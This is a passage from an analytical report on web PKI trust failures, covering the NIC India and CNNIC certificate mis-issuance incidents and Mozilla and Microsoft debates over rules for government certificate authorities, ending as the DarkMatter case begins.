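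If the minister's account is correct, better domain checks would probably not have prevented the incident, because intruders who control an issuing system can bypass them. Network security was more important. According to Ben Wilson, NIC had apparently not adopted the CA/Browser Forum's rules on access, system configuration, monitoring and installing security fixes, and its own promises on these subjects were equivocal. But he conceded that it was unclear which standards, if any, would have stopped the attack.

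Tougher criteria would still have left the CCA supervising a sister organisation. The CCA was an outside regulator for private licensed CAs, but it and NIC were both under the same minister. It also decided which firms could do the audit and received the results. The rules as issued in 2000 required private applicants to post a bond of at least 50 million rupees, which the CCA could use to cover the costs of a CA's negligence. They did not require one from government bodies, so NIC had no money at stake. There is no evidence that anyone in the ministry pressed the CCA to go easy on NIC. The CCA acted against all three intermediates within a day of Google's warning, but that took less independence than finding fault with a sister organisation's work before any outsider had noticed.

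The CCA was also the main source of information about a failure for which it shared responsibility. Its root was at risk, and every additional forged certificate would have reflected badly on its supervision. A commercial CA has a similar reason to understate a breach, but it normally answers to someone outside the company. Here the ministry owned the hacked systems, oversaw the inquiry and decided who could read the report. Even an honest CCA official would have had difficulty convincing Google that there were only four certificates, because no one independent had checked.

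### The commercial CAs' response

The CA Security Council concluded that government CAs should meet the same standards as commercial ones. It wanted browser makers to look much more closely at applications based on "equivalent" audits. It also thought that any government CA that could not meet the commercial standards should be technically restricted to signing for its own government's domains. Ben Wilson added that some root programs were already reconsidering equivalent audits. Microsoft introduced new rules for governments in 2015.

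The council's members sold certificates, so they stood to gain from rules that kept state competitors out of the wider market. Their criticism of internal government audits only partly applies to India, because NIC's auditor was a private company. Commercial standards also do not protect a CA from every intrusion, as the DigiNotar breach had shown three years earlier.

The facts of this case make the proposed restriction easier to defend. If NIC's intermediates had worked only for Indian government domains, Windows would have rejected the certificates for Google and Yahoo regardless of who made them or how. The restriction would also have barely limited NIC's legitimate work, since NIC had no good reason to sign for other domains.

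### Why Firefox users were unaffected

Firefox's store never included the Indian root, though Mozilla had been considering applications from NIC and the CCA for years and had not rejected them. Google knew of no other store outside Windows that included the root, so Macs, Android phones and iPhones were also unaffected.

NIC applied to Mozilla in 2009. The correspondence in Mozilla's *Add NIC (India) Root CA Certificate* begins with a disagreement over whether NIC was an intermediate CA. Mozilla normally admitted only roots, and NIC's certificate was an intermediate beneath the CCA's. NIC replied that it was not an intermediate "in the real sense", because the CCA was a licensing body that signed nothing for end users. One participant thought Mozilla should choose between the CCA and NIC based on whether the CCA's policies ensured that every CA it licensed met Mozilla's standards.

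Kathleen Wilson would not take that on trust, so in 2010 she required each of the seven licensed CAs to apply separately. Mozilla would consider the CCA's root only after accepting all of them. The CCA agreed. Mozilla calls this kind of national licensing root a super-CA.

Wilson also asked NIC repeatedly how it confirmed that an applicant controlled a domain. NIC first promised a clearer practice statement, then said that the procedure was in an audited document and quoted part of it. Under that procedure, staff would look up the domain in public registers and, if in doubt, contact the applicant by telephone, by email or in person. Wilson asked for a link to the document, but NIC did not post one. After a public discussion, she told NIC to make four changes, including putting the minimum steps in its practice statement. NIC published an addendum dated January 2013.

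By then Mozilla had delays of its own, and Wilson apologised for them. Her notes on the new material still listed open questions when Google announced the incident, and she closed NIC's application soon afterwards. Firefox users had benefited from both Mozilla's insistence on details and a long queue. Mozilla had not discovered the weakness that the intruders used, and it might have admitted NIC before June 2014 if both sides had worked faster. The wait also meant that Firefox users got warnings on Indian government sites that relied on the national root.

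### NIC's CA closes and India tries again

When NIC stopped issuing certificates, the halt affected government payment offices as well as websites, because the offices needed digital signatures to make electronic payments. On 7 August, the finance ministry told offices without a valid signature to get one from another licensed CA, according to the Controller General of Accounts' *For issuance / renewal of Digital Signature Key* (2014). NIC itself recommended (n)Code Solutions. The memo describes the halt as lasting "for some time", but NIC is not among the 23 organisations in the Controller of Certifying Authorities' *Licensed CAs*, a list from about 2025. The list does include the Indian army, navy and air force, so the state still runs CAs.

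The other Indian applications to Mozilla also failed. After the incident, Kathleen Wilson said that any licensed CA that applied would have to accept the same seven-domain limit as in Chrome. Mozilla closed *Add eMudhra root certificate* without admitting the company, and the banking CA's application, *Add IDRBT root certificate*, was still incomplete when it closed. *Add SafeScrypt root certificate* had reached public discussion. The CCA then withdrew its request for the old root because it had built a new hierarchy.

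The new design had a separate root for website and code-signing certificates, created in 2015. According to *SSL Certificates*, by the Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA), a licensed CA that wants to issue website certificates must now use a dedicated system that is not connected to a network, which is a sensible answer to a remote intrusion. The additional audit requirements follow those of the CA/Browser Forum, but the CCA still chooses which auditors may do the work. The CCA's *List Of Certificates* issued under the 2015 root does not include NIC, and all seven certificates on it have expired.

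In 2019, the CCA applied to Mozilla again. The CCA's representative, Ramachandran, explained in Mozilla's *Add CCA ROOT CA India* that the accounting firm PwC had written the new audit criteria and that they included WebTrust's requirements. Kathleen Wilson asked whether anything prevented the auditors from issuing ordinary WebTrust statements and seals. Ramachandran replied that, under the existing Act, these were beyond the CCA's regulatory scope. Wilson answered that Mozilla did not accept equivalent audits from anyone.

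Ben Wilson, who had since moved to Mozilla, took over the case and warned in 2020 that he would close it unless the CCA made progress. The CCA responded that it had told its licensed CAs to apply on their own, and Mozilla put the request on hold. Microsoft, by contrast, had admitted both the CCA's 2014 root and the new root for websites to the Windows store by 2019.

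## China, 2015: an unlimited test certificate given to an Egyptian company

In March 2015, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) signed an intermediate certificate for a company in Cairo that wanted to run tests. The certificate could be used to issue certificates for any website, and within two days a firewall in the company's lab had used it to forge certificates for Google. Ernst & Young had performed ordinary WebTrust audits of CNNIC, whereas the French agency had audited itself and India's NIC had relied on a claim of equivalence. CNNIC's case is therefore a better test of what a standard commercial audit can catch.

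### CNNIC's place in the Chinese state

CNNIC runs the registry for domain names ending in .cn. Its *ICANN New gTLD Application*, a request to operate more top-level domains, lists its legal form as a public institution, a kind of non-profit body. According to Mozilla, by 2015 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet regulator, administered CNNIC.

CNNIC applied to join Firefox's root store in 2009. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla asked whether it was a Chinese government organisation. In *Add China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) CA Root Certificate*, CNNIC employee liu_yan answered that it was not. Wilson nonetheless wrote in her summary that CNNIC took orders from the Ministry of Information Industry and was administered by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both descriptions can be true, because a body outside the ministries can still take orders from one.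 Mozilla approved the root, which shipped in Firefox 3.6.

Chinese users then protested, accusing CNNIC of spreading malware and fearing that it would forge certificates for Gmail. One wrote that CNNIC "simply can't say no" to a government order. A Mozilla representative replied that Mozilla had never claimed to protect people from malicious governments, and that new promises from CNNIC would not help because government pressure would override them. He added that if the suspicion was right, someone should be able to produce a forged certificate signed by CNNIC, and until then he saw no clear step for Mozilla to take. Mozilla closed a separate removal request, thomas92911's *Please remove CNNIC CA root certificate from NSS*, as incomplete.

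### Two days in a Cairo test lab

The Egyptian company was Mideast Communication Systems (MCS), whose partners included the firewall makers Palo Alto Networks and Juniper. It approached CNNIC early in 2015. MCS wanted to test a short-lived intermediate certificate before building a secure system for a longer-lived one, and CNNIC agreed.

Mozilla said the test certificate was valid for 23 days, but the certificate's own dates run from 19 March to 3 April, or 15 days, which fits CNNIC's description of a two-week test. Gervase Markham posted those dates in the public discussion that Barnes (2015) opened with *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC*.

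Yin (2015), CNNIC's product manager for certificates, passed on MCS's account of what happened next. MCS received the certificate on Thursday 19 March and started testing the same day. It kept the private key in a Palo Alto firewall set to intercept encrypted traffic. Over the Egyptian weekend, Friday and Saturday, an engineer browsed the internet with Chrome on a lab computer. The firewall forged a certificate for each site, and Chrome, which pins Google's keys, reported the forged certificates for Google's sites.

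Langley (2015) reported in *Maintaining digital certificate security* that Google learned of the certificates on 20 March. Google blocked MCS's intermediate in Chrome and alerted CNNIC and the other browser makers. CNNIC revoked the intermediate on 22 March, within the seven days that the Baseline Requirements allowed for revoking one that had been misused.

Virus Bulletin, a security publication, took the quick discovery as evidence that the CA system corrects its errors rather well (*Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store*, 2015). But the discovery depended on the engineer's choice of browser and websites. With Internet Explorer, or with Chrome on sites outside its built-in list, the engineer would have seen no warning and Google would have received no report.

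### What each party said

CNNIC said that its contract allowed MCS to sign only for domains MCS had registered. A name constraint would have enforced the same limit in browsers that checked for one, but CNNIC's system could not add one. Yin promised to fix this.

MCS blamed human error. It also said that CNNIC had given it no instructions on protecting the key, so it had used what it thought was its most secure system, a firewall. The Baseline Requirements called for hardware certified to level 3 of FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Peter Bowen, a participant in the discussion, found that the firewall had level 3 certification for several parts but only level 2 overall. CNNIC apparently didn't know that MCS had created the key on a firewall.

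Langley considered the explanation consistent with the facts, but added that CNNIC had still delegated its authority to an organisation unfit to hold it. Charles Reiss, another participant, thought MCS's choice of a device built to forge certificates was strong evidence of bad faith. Markham pointed out that many firewalls have this feature and that companies can use it safely with a private root. A company that worked with firewall makers would plausibly have one in its lab, already set up to intercept traffic. Testing the certificate on Google's sites in Google's browser would also have been a strange first step for a company that wanted to spy on somebody.

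Nearly all the evidence came from MCS through CNNIC. MCS's managing director, Amr Farouk, offered to keep the lab unchanged for two days and warned that the logs might be unavailable afterwards. On 26 March, Yin wrote that CNNIC was asking for the firewall logs and screenshots. After a joint investigation, neither Google nor CNNIC believed that anyone had used the forged certificates outside MCS's test network, but outsiders could not check this conclusion.

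### What CNNIC had told Mozilla

The certificate was already a breach before MCS put its key in the firewall. CNNIC's practice statement had no procedure for giving an intermediate to another organisation, and it described the certificates CNNIC issued as ones for end users, which cannot sign further certificates. It also said that CNNIC did not entrust the private keys of its root and intermediate certificates to another agency, although this may have referred only to the keys CNNIC used itself. Yin admitted that the practice statement did not cover outside intermediates and that this was the first one CNNIC had issued.

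The rules allowed CNNIC to give an outside company an unconstrained intermediate only if the company had its own practice statement, a documented and witnessed procedure for creating the key, and an auditor's assessment that it was ready. CNNIC also had to disclose the intermediate publicly before the company could use it. CNNIC met none of these requirements for MCS. It argued that a contract was enough for a test certificate, but a browser has no access to the contract and accepts a test intermediate like any other.

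Mozilla had asked all CAs about these matters four times in the preceding three years.

| Mozilla's request | CNNIC's answer |
|---|---|
| February 2012: stop any interception by subordinate CAs | None of its subordinate CAs did this, and it had never given one to a third party |
| January 2013: search the certificate database for untrustworthy intermediates | It had none |
| July 2013: acknowledge that knowing mis-issuance could cost a CA all its roots | It understood |
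| May 2014: list every unconstrained intermediate | It had three and operated all of them itself |

All four answers may have been true when CNNIC gave them. They establish that CNNIC knew the rules, and Mozilla used them for that purpose, but they could not show what CNNIC would do later. Ten months after the last answer, CNNIC started a new line of business without telling Mozilla or changing its practice statement. Yin said CNNIC had intended to raise the subject with its auditors in April.

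CNNIC had also been slow to correct an earlier fault. Ryan Sleevi noted that in September 2012, while considering CNNIC's application for a second root, Mozilla had found too little random data in CNNIC's certificates. CNNIC did not fix this until January 2014, 476 days later.

### Why an audit might have missed it

CNNIC's most recent audit statement was dated August 2014, and its next audit was due to start in April 2015. CNNIC therefore issued MCS's certificate between audits. An auditor could have found it only by looking back through CNNIC's records, and Mozilla thought there was a significant probability that the next audit would have missed it.

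Mozilla based this judgement on section 17.8 of the Baseline Requirements, which required a quarterly check of one certificate or 3 per cent of those issued, whichever was greater. Mozilla called the check an audit, but the section dealt with self-audits, in which the CA rather than an outside firm drew and examined the sample. CAs still do this today.

If *k* certificates are bad, a random 3 per cent sample has a probability of about 1 − 0.97^k of including at least one of them.

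| Bad certificates | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 99 | 95% |

The last row comes from setting 0.97^k equal to 0.05, which gives *k* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.97, or about 98.4. A CA would have to sign 99 bad certificates in a quarter for its sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

These figures assume that the CA selects certificates at random from a complete list and that the reviewer recognises a bad one. None of this was assured at CNNIC, whose own staff controlled both the list and the selection. They believed that the contract made the test certificate acceptable, so a colleague reviewing it might well have approved it. If the reviewer had only an even chance of spotting the fault, the chance of catching this certificate would fall from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

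Random sampling was a poor method for a CA this small. Google's web crawls had found only 219 unexpired CNNIC certificates. Even if CNNIC had issued all of them in one quarter, it would have had to check only seven, although it could have read all 219 quickly.

The certificate would have expired by the time the audit was properly under way. Mozilla thought that many auditors who found it after that would not have issued a qualified opinion, which is how an auditor formally reports a failing. Mozilla received only the opinion, so it might never have heard of the certificate even if Ernst & Young had found it.

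Auditors had better ways than sampling to find the test certificate. If CNNIC had really discussed outside intermediates with them in April, they would have learned of the test then. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements* (2014) also required a CA to log every certificate it issued, make its logs available to the auditor, and keep each certificate for at least seven years after it expired. A person also had to give a direct command each time a root key signed anything. Such signatures should be rare, so an auditor could compare every one with the three intermediates that CNNIC had disclosed. If the log was complete, this check would find one undisclosed intermediate as easily as ninety-nine.

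### From a domain limit to a cut-off date

Barnes, who worked for Mozilla, first proposed limiting CNNIC's root to certain domains, as Mozilla had done with the French root. He argued that better procedures might not help because a customer had caused the problem. Markham objected that if CNNIC could not have prevented the problem, it was not to blame and no CA could safely give anyone an intermediate. Sleevi's list of the rules CNNIC had broken showed that it could have prevented the problem, since following them would have kept the certificate out of MCS's firewall.

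Limiting CNNIC's root to Chinese domains would also have been a poor remedy. In the scans available to Mozilla, 481 CNNIC certificates were for .cn domains and 203 were for .com, so the limit would have broken many existing websites. It would still have let CNNIC issue certificates for .cn, although CNNIC had ignored its own practice statement. By the end of March, Barnes thought a limit had little to do with the real concern, whether CNNIC would keep to its obligations.

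Several participants wanted Mozilla to remove the roots altogether. Bowen did not want to punish website owners who had chosen CNNIC in good faith, and suggested accepting existing certificates while rejecting new ones. Google and Mozilla each adopted a version of this idea.

| | Google | Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
| CNNIC's roots | Chrome stops trusting them | They stay in the store |
| Existing certificates | Accepted for a limited time if on a public list | Accepted if dated before 1 April 2015 |
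| New certificates | Rejected | Rejected if dated 1 April 2015 or later |
| Conditions for return | A new application, once CNNIC publishes all its certificates in Certificate Transparency logs | A new application, possibly with additional steps |

In *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates*, Mozilla called it an "egregious practice" to give MCS an unconstrained intermediate without any oversight of the key. Microsoft blocked MCS's intermediate, but Sophos' *TLS certificate blunder revisited* (2015) described the four big browser makers as evenly split on whether to keep trusting CNNIC itself, with Microsoft and Apple continuing to do so. Internet Explorer and Safari users therefore remained exposed to any further mistake by CNNIC.

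### How a CA could cheat a date rule

The CA writes the start date into each certificate, and the signature doesn't prove when it was made. If CNNIC had signed a certificate in June 2015 and dated it 15 March, a browser that checked only the date would have accepted it. Sleevi immediately pointed out that a date rule relies on the honesty of a CA that has just lost the browser maker's trust.

A published list of existing certificates can expose backdating. If CNNIC had to hand over a complete list in April, a certificate it issued in June and backdated would not be on it. Anyone who found that certificate could use the list to show that CNNIC had either backdated it or left it out. Markham suggested threatening to remove CNNIC's roots immediately if this happened. CNNIC's customers would then have had to replace all their certificates quickly, and might have taken action against CNNIC.

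Google planned for Chrome to check the list and reject any certificate missing from it, so backdating would achieve nothing. Mozilla at first planned to use the list only as evidence. Firefox would then have accepted a backdated certificate until somebody noticed it, which might have taken a long time if the certificate was used against only a few people. Mozilla later closed this gap by building a list of older certificates into its code.

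Barnes preferred a list with full details of each certificate, but thought serial numbers would be enough to recognise backdated certificates if CNNIC was reluctant to publish more. Serial numbers would not, however, have exposed any other bad certificate that CNNIC had signed before handing over the list. Outsiders would have needed the full certificates to see which domains each one covered and whether it could sign further certificates. Rob Stradling of Comodo suggested that CNNIC publish the full certificates in Certificate Transparency logs.

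### Whether Mozilla treated CNNIC consistently

Intermediates from other CAs had ended up in interception devices before CNNIC's did. Mozilla explained its decision by comparing the case with earlier ones, including cases involving two commercial CAs.

| CA | What it did | Mozilla's response |
|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, 2012 | Knowingly gave a company two unconstrained intermediates for interception | Blocked both certificates but took no action against the CA |
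| TurkTrust, 2013 | Signed intermediates when it meant to sign ordinary website certificates | Blocked two certificates, delayed a new root for about five months and had the CA undergo an additional audit |
| CNNIC, 2015 | Knowingly gave a company an unconstrained intermediate for tests | Blocked the certificate and refused all new ones from the CA |

TurkTrust's case is clearly different from CNNIC's because TurkTrust never intended to create an intermediate certificate. An organisation later loaded one of TurkTrust's certificates into an interception device, and nobody established how it knew the certificate would work, or whether it was a fluke. An additional audit is a reasonable response to a faulty process, but it is less useful against a CA that deliberately breaks its own rules.

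Trustwave's conduct looks worse than CNNIC's because its customer bought the certificates to intercept traffic, while CNNIC's contract prohibited interception. The best justification for treating Trustwave more leniently is timing. According to Sleevi, there was some confusion in early 2012 about whether the rules allowed what Trustwave did. Mozilla responded by telling every CA that the rules did not allow it and giving them about two months to revoke such certificates. CNNIC had acknowledged that message and three later ones.

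Timing cannot explain why France, whose Treasury broke the same rule after the warning, could still obtain new certificates for French domains. Mozilla answered that CNNIC had given its intermediate to a different organisation, and that violating its own practice statement was especially serious. The difference is real, but Mozilla was judging CNNIC's decision, not the damage. As far as anyone could establish, the CNNIC incident exposed only one engineer's browsing over a weekend, while the French device had inspected the traffic of an unknown number of officials.

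Peter Gutmann, another participant in the discussion, suggested that there was an informal rule against CAs that were Chinese, Arab, Persian or Turkic. He argued that many CAs had broken the Baseline Requirements, some by selling thousands of certificates for internal network names, and that Mozilla should apply its standard to all of them. Markham replied that certificates for internal names did not yet break the rules, and said he was disappointed that Gutmann would make such a serious accusation without careful analysis. Kurt Roeckx agreed that some people on the list distrusted the Chinese government, but said he had not seen Mozilla base a decision on that distrust.

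Wang (2015), of the Chinese CA WoSign, made a similar complaint to the CA/Browser Forum, noting that Comodo and TurkTrust had also issued wrong certificates for Google and had kept their roots. Sleevi referred him to Mozilla's analysis, and Wang replied that he found it clear.

The precedents do not prove prejudice, since Mozilla's rules had become stricter and CNNIC had broken more of them at once. CNNIC's small size may also have made a severe penalty easier to impose. It had only a few hundred known certificates, so Google and Mozilla could list those and reject any others without disrupting many websites. Trustwave's case does show that a CA with worse intentions had earlier gone unpunished.

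### CNNIC's protest and GreatFire's accusation

On 25 March, CNNIC (2015) denied issuing any certificate for an interception attack and reserved the right to take legal action over media reports. The next day, Yin asked Mozilla to keep the root, arguing that the mis-issuance had been unintentional. Matt Palmer, a participant who favoured removal, answered that an accident was in some ways worse, because it meant the controls CNNIC claimed to have did not work. But CNNIC had signed the intermediate on purpose, so only MCS's forgeries could have been accidental.

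In its announcement of 1 April, Google praised CNNIC for its "proactive steps" and invited it to reapply. CNNIC's *Declaration* (2015), published the next day, called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and assured existing customers that CNNIC would protect their rights.

GreatFire, a group that campaigns against Chinese censorship, went further. It claimed in *Evidence shows CNNIC and CAC behind MITM attacks* that Google had supplied concrete proof that CNNIC, and by extension the Cyberspace Administration, was complicit in interception. It linked the incident to October 2014 attacks on users of Apple's iCloud, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Outlook, and said it had evidence that those attacks came from the Chinese internet backbone.

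Google's post does not support this claim, since Google attributed the forged certificates to MCS and reported no sign of abuse. An attack from the Chinese backbone would point to someone with access to the national network, but it would implicate CNNIC's CA only if the attackers had used a certificate signed under its root. GreatFire's article does not mention such a certificate from the 2014 attacks. Mozilla's representative had asked for this proof years earlier, and the MCS certificates did not provide it, because they came from a lab in Cairo and apparently affected only the company that made them.

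A lack of proof does not make CNNIC independent of the state. Daniel Micay, who took part in Mozilla's discussion, argued that the Chinese military would naturally hide behind a distant company. That is possible, but by this reasoning any evidence pointing away from China would count against CNNIC. Asked about GreatFire's accusations, foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said all parties should stop accusing each other without proof, according to AFP's *Beijing behind Internet security violation* (2015).

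The authorities apparently tried to suppress news of the incident. GreatFire reported in *CNNIC censored Google and Mozilla's posts about CNNIC CA* that translations of both companies' posts had disappeared from Chinese websites. The blogger William Long, who had translated Google's post, said that a provincial government press office had phoned and told him to delete it immediately. GreatFire blamed CNNIC in its headline, but Long's account suggests that a different public body was responsible.

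### What became of the roots

Mozilla applied the cut-off to both of CNNIC's roots, the original and one for "extended validation" certificates, which require closer checks on the applicant's identity. Both were still restricted on a later Mozilla list, which appears to date from before the French root left Firefox in January 2017. The rules had allowed website certificates to last up to five years, so as long as the cut-off stayed in force, the last CNNIC certificates Firefox accepted would have expired by about spring 2020.

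## Whether governments should face separate audit rules and limits

CNNIC broke its own rules despite passing the same kind of audit as a commercial CA, whereas the French and Indian CAs had relied on audits that their governments organised. In 2015, Microsoft and Mozilla considered whether to treat governments as a separate class of signer. Microsoft wrote special rules for them, while Mozilla debated a limit on all government CAs for a month without adopting one. But in 2019 Mozilla shut out DarkMatter, a company in the United Arab Emirates, although nobody had caught it signing a forged certificate.

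### Microsoft's two options

Until 2015, Microsoft let a government CA claim that an audit under local law was equivalent to a standard one. Peter Bowen described this arrangement and noted that Microsoft was phasing it out in *Name-constraining government CAs, or not*, a discussion opened by Markham (2015). Microsoft's new rules in mid-2015 gave government CAs a choice, and those already in the program had until their current audit expired.

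| | Standard audit | Equivalent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | WebTrust or ETSI | The country's own laws, plus evidence that the audit substantially meets WebTrust or ETSI |
| Who decides that the auditor is qualified | WebTrust, or a national authority under the ETSI system | The government itself |
| Websites the CA may sign for | Any | Government-controlled domains only |
| Other certificates, such as those for email | No special limit | Only for country codes over which the state has sovereign control |

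Under the 2015 version of Microsoft's rules, a government CA that chose the standard audit also had to sign a commercial contract and use a separate root for its commercial certificates. The separate root was useful because, if the CA mis-issued a commercial certificate, Microsoft could block that root without cutting off tax offices and courts. The risk of that disruption had made Mozilla hesitate over France. The later audit rules, on Microsoft's documentation site, no longer include either condition, and Microsoft now treats a government CA with a standard audit as a commercial one.

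Microsoft has also changed its definition of a government CA. In 2015, the term covered any body established by a sovereign government and under direct or indirect state control "anywhere in the PKI chain" (PKI, or public key infrastructure, is the system of keys and certificates). Under the later definition, a government CA is one that has signed Microsoft's agreement for governments. Microsoft therefore doesn't have to decide whether a post office or a half-private company counts as part of the state. But the label no longer indicates who controls a CA, and Microsoft classifies a state-owned CA that signs the commercial agreement as commercial.

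### The auditor's letter and the domain limit

For an equivalent audit, the government CA selects a third party, and the auditor writes an attestation letter to Microsoft. The letter must contain:

- a statement that an independent agency, authorised by the government, issued the audit;
- the government's criteria for qualifying auditors, and confirmation that this auditor meets them;
- the laws and regulations against which the auditor assessed the CA, and confirmation that the CA complies with them;
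- an explanation of how those laws are equivalent to WebTrust or ETSI;
- a list of the CAs and outside parties that may issue certificates on the government CA's behalf, and the full hierarchy of certificates;
- the start and end dates of the audit period.

These requirements would have improved on the earlier audits in France and India. ANSSI could hardly have called itself an independent agency when auditing its own root, and the auditor of India's NIC would have had to explain its claim of equivalence instead of just asserting it. The requirements are weaker on independence from the state, because an agency under the same minister could qualify if the government authorised it and called it independent. The letter also doesn't have to describe the auditor's tests, how many certificates the auditor read, or any faults that the CA corrected.

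Microsoft has worded the domain limit in different ways. Its 2015 program rules restricted government CAs to ".gov domains", which taken literally would cover only the United States. The audit rules refer to government-controlled domains. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* limit government CAs to "government-issued top level domains", which each CA's contract lists. A contract listing a whole country domain such as .fr would allow far more than one listing gouv.fr. An outsider who finds a suspicious certificate cannot tell from the published rules whether the contract permits it.

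Neither document says whether Windows itself rejects certificates outside the list. If Windows does not, the limit is only a contractual promise, like the one CNNIC's Egyptian customer had just broken. By contrast, Chrome's limits on the French and Indian roots were in the browser's code.

### What a standard audit leaves open

Microsoft limits the domains a government CA can serve if the CA has a weaker audit, and removes the limit once the CA passes a standard one. A weaker audit gives outsiders less assurance that a CA protects its keys and checks its applicants, so it makes sense to let that CA endanger fewer websites. This is a reasonable way to deal with incompetence, and it gives governments a reason to accept outside auditors.

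A WebTrust auditor does not examine whether a competent government might later order a forged certificate to intercept traffic. A state planning such an order could pay for a standard audit, pass it honestly and obtain the right to sign certificates for every website. Ryan Sleevi put the cost of designing, setting up and running a compliant CA at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a serious expense for a small company but not for an intelligence service.

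Microsoft's domain limit would have applied to ANSSI and NIC because of the audits they had at the time, and it would have forbidden the certificates for Google domains signed under their roots. CNNIC had a standard audit, so it could have avoided the limit.

A standard audit still has some value against a hostile state. It requires logs that an outsider can inspect, so officials who wanted to issue a secret certificate would have to falsify those logs or involve more people. This makes abuse riskier for the officials, but Microsoft learns nothing about their intentions from the audit.

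### Mozilla looks for a definition

Microsoft told the CA/Browser Forum in April 2015 that it was considering limits on government CAs, but shared its draft only under a confidentiality agreement. Markham wanted Mozilla to settle its own position before Microsoft announced anything. On 14 May, he asked whether government CAs as a class posed different security risks from commercial CAs and, if so, whether name constraints would help.

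He listed ten CAs in Mozilla's program that might count as governmental, and twelve more that had applied. Only two of the ten, those of France and Turkey, had auditors from another part of their own government. The other eight had independent auditors, so a rule aimed only at unusual auditors would have changed little.

Mozilla had already tried to define the class in an unfinished draft, Mozilla's *Government Certification Authorities*. Each candidate definition had a problem:

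| Possible test | Problem |
|---|---|
| A government owns or operates the CA | Unclear for bodies such as CNNIC or HARICA, a CA run by Greece's university network |
| The CA supplies certificates to a government agency | Probably true of every CA in the program |
| "Government" is in its name | Easy to avoid by choosing another name |
| It uses a government's internal audit | Misses state CAs with commercial auditors |
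| More than a set share of its certificates go to its own government | Needs a threshold, and misses state CAs that serve the public |
| It has authority over a set of domain names | Describes a domain registry as well as a government |

The draft raised another difficulty with the last test. A registry that controls a domain can change its records to convince any CA that it owns a name under that domain. Constraining the registry's own CA to those names therefore takes little power away from the registry.

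Sleevi also raised borderline cases. The government of Luxembourg had founded LuxTrust together with private financial firms. Certinomis relied on the French post office to check identities. Some people suspected Verizon, which also ran a CA, of helping US intelligence. Eric Mill, a US federal employee speaking for himself, accepted that such cases were ambiguous and proposed leaving them unconstrained. He wanted to limit only plainly governmental bodies that sought to sign certificates for their own sites.

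Sleevi then checked how many of the ten CAs fitted that description. HARICA already had name constraints and Japan's government CA signed almost entirely for government sites, but most of the others also served companies or citizens. Limiting them to government domains would have suited very few. Voluntary limits had not worked well either. According to the draft, most government CAs that Mozilla asked said they needed to issue for .com, and even those willing to accept a constraint wanted .org and .edu.

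### The case for a limit

Mill's main argument was that Mozilla has less leverage over governments than over commercial CAs. Removal from Firefox can destroy a commercial CA, whose customers will leave and may sue. A government can treat removal as an inconvenience, put its root on citizens' computers by other means, or tell people to use a different browser. He thought this justified treating governments differently, even if they were no less honest than companies.

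Markham agreed and pointed to Brazil, whose government CA had failed for years to meet Mozilla's requirements and seemed unconcerned. A government can also order all public websites to use its CA, in which case removing the root harms people who have to visit those sites. Brian Smith went further, arguing that browser makers would never dare to remove a root that essential services depended on. Sleevi rejected Smith's prediction that governments might fight removal in secret courts as speculation that would apply equally to commercial CAs. He accepted Smith's point that public bodies may have to wait for a budget before they can correct a fault, but said that their roots should then be removed, as they would be for a small company without enough money.

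Peter Kurrasch analyzed the question in terms of motive, means and opportunity. To use a forged certificate, an attacker usually has to control part of the network between the victim and the website. Many governments can do that, but few CAs can. A state with its own CA can therefore both issue a forged certificate and intercept the traffic. A name constraint prevents software that enforces it from accepting the CA's certificates for foreign websites.

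### The case against

Several participants replied that a government without a CA could compel a private one. Matt Palmer thought that both kinds of CA could do the same damage and should meet the same standards. Markham saw three differences: some governments cannot legally demand a certificate in secret, most have no commercial CA on their territory, and a company could plead that discovery would ruin its business. These obstacles make compulsion harder for many states, but less so for a country with a large CA industry and strong secrecy laws.

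Opponents also disputed the claim about leverage. Sleevi recalled that the removal of DigiNotar, a private company, had disrupted Dutch public services so badly that the government advised people to click through browser warnings. He took this to show that governments are also harmed when browsers distrust a certificate authority. But the case also supports Smith's argument, because browser makers had delayed their response to accommodate the Dutch government.

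Sleevi also objected on behalf of people who distrust their own state. Some countries require businesses to use a CA that the government runs or licenses. If browsers confined those CAs to the national domain, a business would have to move its website there, and the government could then seize its address more easily. He worried that a measure meant to limit state power would reinforce national borders on the internet.

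Kurt Roeckx criticised country-wide limits because he could not see why Mozilla should accept that a government might abuse its CA against websites in its own country. He would have supported a limit only if it restricted the CA to the government's own sites. Mill liked that version because it follows the boundary of an organisation instead of a territory, but Markham observed that some countries have no equivalent of gov.uk.

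Bowen proposed a compromise close to Microsoft's, under which every CA, governmental or not, would either pass a standard audit or accept a name constraint. Sleevi found three faults in it:

1. Users of a country's domain would get weaker protection than users of .com.
2. A state CA could skip the costs that its private competitors in the same country had to pay.
3. An American company might ask to sign for .com without any audit, since the rule did not depend on being a government.

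He also checked which of the ten CAs would pass Bowen's audit test. Only four would, one each in Spain, the Netherlands, Greece and China. One of them was CNNIC, and another, the Dutch government's PKIoverheid, had supervised DigiNotar. Ten CAs are too few to measure how well audits predict trouble, but the result did not support a rule that treated the audit as decisive.

The discussion stopped on 12 June 2015, soon after participants found Microsoft's published rules. Markham had hoped to document a decision so that nobody would have to repeat the debate, but he didn't announce a decision in that discussion. Mozilla's draft page also stayed a draft. In practice, Mozilla kept applying its ordinary audit rules to everyone and imposed domain limits only in individual cases.

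The participants disagreed less than the length of their argument suggests. Sleevi did not object to constraining a CA that already signed only for its own government's sites. The constraint would not restrict such a CA's existing work, and it would protect everyone else. But no single rule for "government CAs" could also suit a state CA that serves the public, because limiting it to its own country would mainly protect foreigners, and limiting it to government domains would end much of its business.

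### DarkMatter

DarkMatter was a cybersecurity company in Abu Dhabi that did much of its work for the UAE government. It was privately owned, so it was not a state signer in the way ANSSI was. When it applied to join Mozilla's root store at the end of 2017, Firefox already accepted its certificates because QuoVadis, an established commercial CA, had signed intermediates for it. DarkMatter had passed WebTrust audits.

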